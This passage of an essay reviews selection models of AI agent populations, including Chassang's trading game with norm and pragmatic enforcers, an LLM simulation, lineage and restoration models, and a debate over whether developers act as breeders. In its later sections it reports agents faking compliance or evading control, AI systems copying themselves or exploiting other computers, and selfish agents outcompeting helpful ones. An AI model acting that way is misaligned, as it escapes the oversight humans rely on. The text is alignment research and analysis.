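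A further rule could tell agents to refuse tolerant partners too, but agents could drop that rule without penalty because no other rule enforces it. The same is true of the last rule in a chain of any length, and when that rule disappears, the one before it becomes the last. Chassang proves that no population relying on a finite chain is evolutionarily stable while humans still receive anything, whereas a population of purely selfish agents is stable.

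The solution in the model is a rule that covers itself: refuse any partner whose principles are weaker than yours, including this one. It resembles the "moralistic" strategy in human groups, whose followers also punish anyone who fails to punish. An agent that abandons any part of the norm can trade only with other deserters. If selfish agents make up a share u of the population, they invest u on average and norm enforcers invest (1 − s)(1 − u), where s is the share that enforcers give to humans. The enforcers do better as long as

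u < (1 − s)/(2 − s).

With s = 0.5, the norm survives any invasion by less than a third of the population, so it is evolutionarily stable. Altruistic punishment in human groups strengthens the group by protecting cooperation, an advantage this norm lacks.

### Why the norm still fails in the long run

Evolutionary stability describes how a very large population responds to one small invasion. In a finite population, selfish agents can exceed the critical third by chance, and mutations, which are random changes in an agent's principles, keep reintroducing them. The relevant test is therefore stochastic stability. A norm is stochastically stable if the population still spends much of its time following it when mutations are rare but never stop.

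Suppose there are N farms, k of them selfish, and one farm changes hands at a time. When the number of selfish farms next changes, the odds that it falls rather than rises are (1 − s)(N − k)/k. Multiplying these odds for every k from 1 to N − 1 cancels the factors N − k and k and leaves (1 − s)^(N−1). This product is the chance that one enforcer takes over a selfish population, divided by the chance that one selfish agent takes over a population of enforcers. If mutations in the two directions are equally common, the long-run share of enforcers is

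(1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)].

With s = 0.5 and N = 10, the share is about 0.2 per cent. Giving humans less helps only in small populations. With s = 0.1, the share is 28 per cent for 10 farms but 0.6 per cent for 50.

The formula doesn't show how soon the norm collapses. With 50 farms and s = 0.5, only about one selfish mutant in 400 million would take over a population of enforcers, so a population that started with the norm could keep it for an extremely long time if mutations were as rare as the proof assumes. Frequent mutations make collapse much more likely, because several selfish agents can appear at once and trade with each other. Mutations towards selfishness are also probably more common than mutations back, since there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

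### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Norm enforcers do badly as a minority because they give away beer and turn down most partners when they need to grow. Chassang therefore proposes pragmatic enforcers, whose behaviour depends on how common they are. When they are few, they trade with everyone and give humans nothing. Once they are in the majority, they trade only with each other. They start giving to humans at a threshold above a majority, and give the full share s only when they make up nearly the whole population.

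If pragmatic enforcers start giving only when they make up at least 1/(2 − s) of the population, or two-thirds for s = 0.5, selfish agents never have an advantage over them. In the long run, the population then spends at least half its time in the pragmatic state. In Chassang's numerical example, pragmatic enforcers start refusing outsiders when they make up 50 per cent of the population, start giving at 85 per cent and give the full half at 95 per cent. With these thresholds and ten farms, the calculation that gave 0.2 per cent for norm enforcers gives about 99 per cent for pragmatic enforcers.

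However, humans get nothing while the pragmatic agents are few. An evaluator who placed one among selfish agents could not tell it from the others. Whether such an agent is aligned depends on the population around it, so an agent tested alone could fail even though its type serves humans best in the long run.

### A trial with language models

Chassang also ran the game with an OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, making every decision. In each of 100 rounds, 40 of the 100 farms changed hands. An agent's constitution had ten slots for principles and was its only memory, so the agent also had to use it to store what it had learned about which seeds grew best. After each round, each farm had a one-in-four chance that the model would rewrite one randomly chosen slot from scratch, using only the latest results. Every agent then revised its constitution.

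Altruists, enforcers and norm enforcers started with a rule to return at least half their beer to humans. Enforcers also refused partners that did not commit to returning at least 40 per cent, and norm enforcers refused partners that were not selective about their own partners. Pragmatic enforcers gave half if their partner was committed to sharing and 30 per cent otherwise. They relaxed their trading rules when the population's average gift fell below 40 per cent. The table gives averages over ten runs for each constitution.

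| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave a larger share than simple enforcers, but they refused so many trades that humans received almost the same amount of beer. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades but gave humans about a quarter more beer, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

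The share given to humans declined over time under every constitution. In the last 20 rounds, it averaged about 6 per cent under the three constitutions without the pragmatic rules. Agents' commitments to humans grew weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds, but few agents became openly selfish. Agents kept refusing partners after most of the generosity had gone, so the harm from this norm lasted longer than its benefit.

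Most of this decline may have come from overwriting rather than selection. The rule about giving to humans occupied one of ten slots, so it had a 2.5 per cent chance of being overwritten each round. If no agent ever rediscovered the rule, and agents without it gave nothing, overwriting alone would cut the average gift from 50 to about 5 per cent by round 90, even if the agents to be copied were chosen at random. In terms of the Price equation, that would be a failure of transmission. Awarding new farms at random in some runs would show how much selection adds to the decline.

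The differences between constitutions are better evidence that enforcement helps, because all the constitutions were overwritten at the same rate. But the differences could also arise because the longer constitutions mention giving to humans in more than one rule, so an agent that lost the main rule might have inferred it from the others.

Populations of a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, ranked in the same order, giving 16.9, 25.2, 27.1 and 34.4 per cent. With gpt-5-mini, Chassang ran each constitution once under each of two methods for choosing which principle to rewrite. Pragmatic enforcers gave the most under both methods, but norm enforcers gave less than simple enforcers under one of them.

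### What enforcement between agents requires

Agents in the model can read each other's constitutions before they trade. Companies may publish their models' principles, but a trading partner can't easily check that an agent applies them to every decision. A selfish agent with a generous constitution would benefit from the trade without giving anything in return. Chassang suggests that agents could judge each other by past choices instead, which would require a reliable record of those choices.

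Production must also stay decentralised for the norm to hold. Refusing to trade with an agent threatens it only if it depends on trading partners, so a company whose agents handled every step from barley to beer could ignore the norm. A market with only a few model developers doesn't necessarily have this problem, because many separate agents can run on the same model.

The model copies whole agents, whereas in the Hugging Face incident goals and methods spread through text. Humans in the model also have no control after they write the first constitutions. If humans awarded the new farms themselves, they could help an agent that gives away a share s outgrow a selfish one by giving it more than 1/(1 − s) times as many farms for each unit of beer invested. For s = 0.5, that is more than twice as many.

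Human control would not help much if humans could not tell which agents deserved rewards. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes this problem. According to *Interactive Alignment*, humans remain in charge in the model, but prices need not reflect what each AI contributes, so AIs that promote themselves can spread, and the production of final goods collapses.

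### Copies that face the same risk

Copies of one model often succeed or fail together, and this changes what selection favours. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a lineage, meaning all the copies of an agent. In every generation, each copy either completes a task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. For example, it might send a requested document or withhold it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that chose the rewarded action leaves m copies, and the others leave none.

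Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 per cent. The table shows how lineages do if each successful agent makes two copies of itself.

| Share of copies that do the task | Chance that a copy is rewarded | Typical growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.05 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

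A single copy does best by always doing the task. But a lineage in which every copy does so disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct, on average in the fifth generation. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so good years can't make up for a year that leaves no copies. If p is the frequency with which the environment rewards the task and f is the share of copies that do it, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

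log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The lineage grows fastest when f = p, that is, when its copies split in the same proportion as the rewards, much as an investor spreads money over several outcomes. If each copy's luck were independent, always doing the task would be best for the lineage too. If the reward is common to all copies in half the generations, the best share is 88 per cent.

Brennan and colleagues treat a lineage as aligned when it matches the rewards humans give, provided those rewards reflect appropriate conduct. Selection favours lineages that match human rewards, whether those rewards encourage good or bad conduct. If humans never reward the task action in a certain situation, the fastest-growing lineage never takes it there. If they reward breaking the rule four times out of five, selection favours breaking it four times out of five.

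Training can easily supply the wrong rewards. A test environment that scores only completed tasks favours lineages that always do the task, and these die out once they meet humans who sometimes reward conduct. Giving the task and conduct fixed weights doesn't solve the problem, because if the task has any positive weight, a large enough prize makes the agent choose the task even where humans never reward that choice.

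Brennan and colleagues' alternative is an agent that learns from how often each action has brought a reward. Suppose it has seen humans reward conduct 80 times and the task 20 times, so it does the task 20 per cent of the time. After 60 rounds in an environment that rewards only tasks, the counts are equal and it does the task half the time. With ten times as much experience of humans, the same change takes 600 rounds. An agent that forgets old experience loses this protection. Even an agent that remembers everything breaks the rule more often long before its overall habit reverses.

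### When humans restore the agents that help them

A shared failure could also favour agents that help humans, if humans decide which agents recover. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) call an agent aligned when it serves humans in a way that reduces its own reproduction. Benefits to humanity in general don't make up for this loss, because rival lineages share in them, so the helpful lineage needs some advantage that the others don't get.

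In the model, a failure such as a power shortage or a fault in shared software occasionally hits every copy in a lineage at once, and humans then restore some of the copies. Helping humans slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but it saves the lineage after a failure if humans mostly restore copies that have helped them.

Let d be the probability of a shared failure in a generation, and c the share of resources that an agent gives up by helping. Let a be the accuracy of restoration: humans restore a helpful agent with probability a and a selfish one with probability 1 − a. Finally, let h be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity. If humans offer no other reward, selection favours a lineage in which the share of helpful behaviour is

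d/c − (1 − d)(1 − a + h)/(2a − 1),

or 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. The table shows the result when failures strike in 2 per cent of generations and helping costs 10 per cent of an agent's resources.

| Accuracy of human restoration | Capacity to restore itself, relative to humans | Helpful behaviour that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
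| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

In this example, helpful behaviour disappears once a lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about a fifth of humans' capacity to restore it, however accurately humans choose. Helpful behaviour can also disappear without new technology, because a growing AI population leaves less human help for each agent.

Rewards in normal times work better. If humans reward helpful and selfish agents with the same accuracy, and each reward is worth a share B of an agent's normal growth, selection favours helping all the time when

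(2a − 1)B ≥ c.

If the reward is 90 per cent accurate and the cost is 10 per cent, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule for cooperation among relatives, except that the accuracy of the reward replaces relatedness.

Humans must also spend resources to check which agents deserve support, while everybody benefits from better-behaved agents. Lo and Zhao therefore treat checking as a public good, and show that natural selection among humans eliminates it when the benefits are fully shared. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because one human generation spans perhaps 25 to 120 generations of AI systems, and people can arrange for checking faster than they can evolve a tendency to do it. For example, a government could fund inspectors from taxes, as it does for food.

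Selection can also favour some helpful behaviour but maintain less of it than humans need to survive. This can happen when selfish AI activity harms humans and AI becomes more abundant. In one set of simulations, human numbers and helpful behaviour either rose together or fell together. Humans prevailed within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs that differed only in the timing of failures. That percentage depends on invented parameters, but the runs show how the same agents and the same people could end up in opposite situations.

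Lo and Zhao find that when evaluations are imperfect, genuine compliance wins only if penalties for selfishness are strong enough to discourage it but not so strong that agents do better by faking compliance or evading control. Once the restrictions end, alignment erodes unless humans continue to reward it.

### Whether developers are breeders

These models all assume that agents differ, that the differences affect how often they are copied, and that copies resemble their originals. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave these as the conditions for natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets these conditions and that competition will favour selfish systems, those that expand their influence at humans' expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument.

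Hendrycks anticipated the objection that developers choose which systems to copy. A developer could breed agents without selfish traits, but if those agents were less competitive, other developers would supply selfish ones. Society might also come to depend too heavily on certain agents to replace them. Hendrycks therefore counts a developer's effort to make a system more competitive as natural selection.

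In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich answer that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. AI developers foresee some of the effects of a change, borrow ideas from rival systems and sometimes start a design from scratch. Like the people who bred tame animals, they can select for obedience. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly expects selection for usefulness to produce flattery rather than a drive to dominate.

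This is a good answer to the claim that AI systems will acquire the drives of wild animals. It is a weaker answer to Chassang's model, which doesn't require those drives, only that agents that keep more resources leave more copies. Breeders also select for their own purposes, so domestication can produce agents that are aligned with whoever chooses them but don't protect anyone else, such as the customers of colluding shops.

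*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. It argues that because anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, many users, hobbyists and competitors shape which versions spread. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (Boudry) replies that these people are still breeders. Thousands of people with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, it argues, and a similar variety among those selecting AI systems should make it less likely that all the systems turn selfish. The comparison works only if the selectors want different things. Companies that all select for revenue could push their agents in the same direction without coordinating.

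In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeding can fail even under full human control, because evaluators see only what a complex system does and can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts the risk but points out that breeders have always selected animals by their visible traits. Copying makes the problem worse for AI. Testers running 10,000 tests would probably miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks, but if a million copies of the agent each did one task, about ten would fail.

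The two sides also disagree about how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but warn that the ability makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry replies that humans still set the selection criteria even for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly modifies its own code, because scores on coding tests largely determine which versions reproduce.

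Both sides want to prevent self-replicating agents from spreading freely. Boudry also accepts Müller and colleagues' warning that imperfect attempts to eliminate such agents would favour those best at evading elimination, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Chassang uses the same comparison to argue against repeatedly testing agents behind weak safeguards. He also uses it to argue for keeping some advanced models in reserve so that other agents can't adapt to them.

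Regulators would need to know when breeding is turning into uncontrolled evolution, so Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable thresholds. One could be set on Lo and Zhao's h, which is agents' capacity to restore themselves relative to the human capacity.
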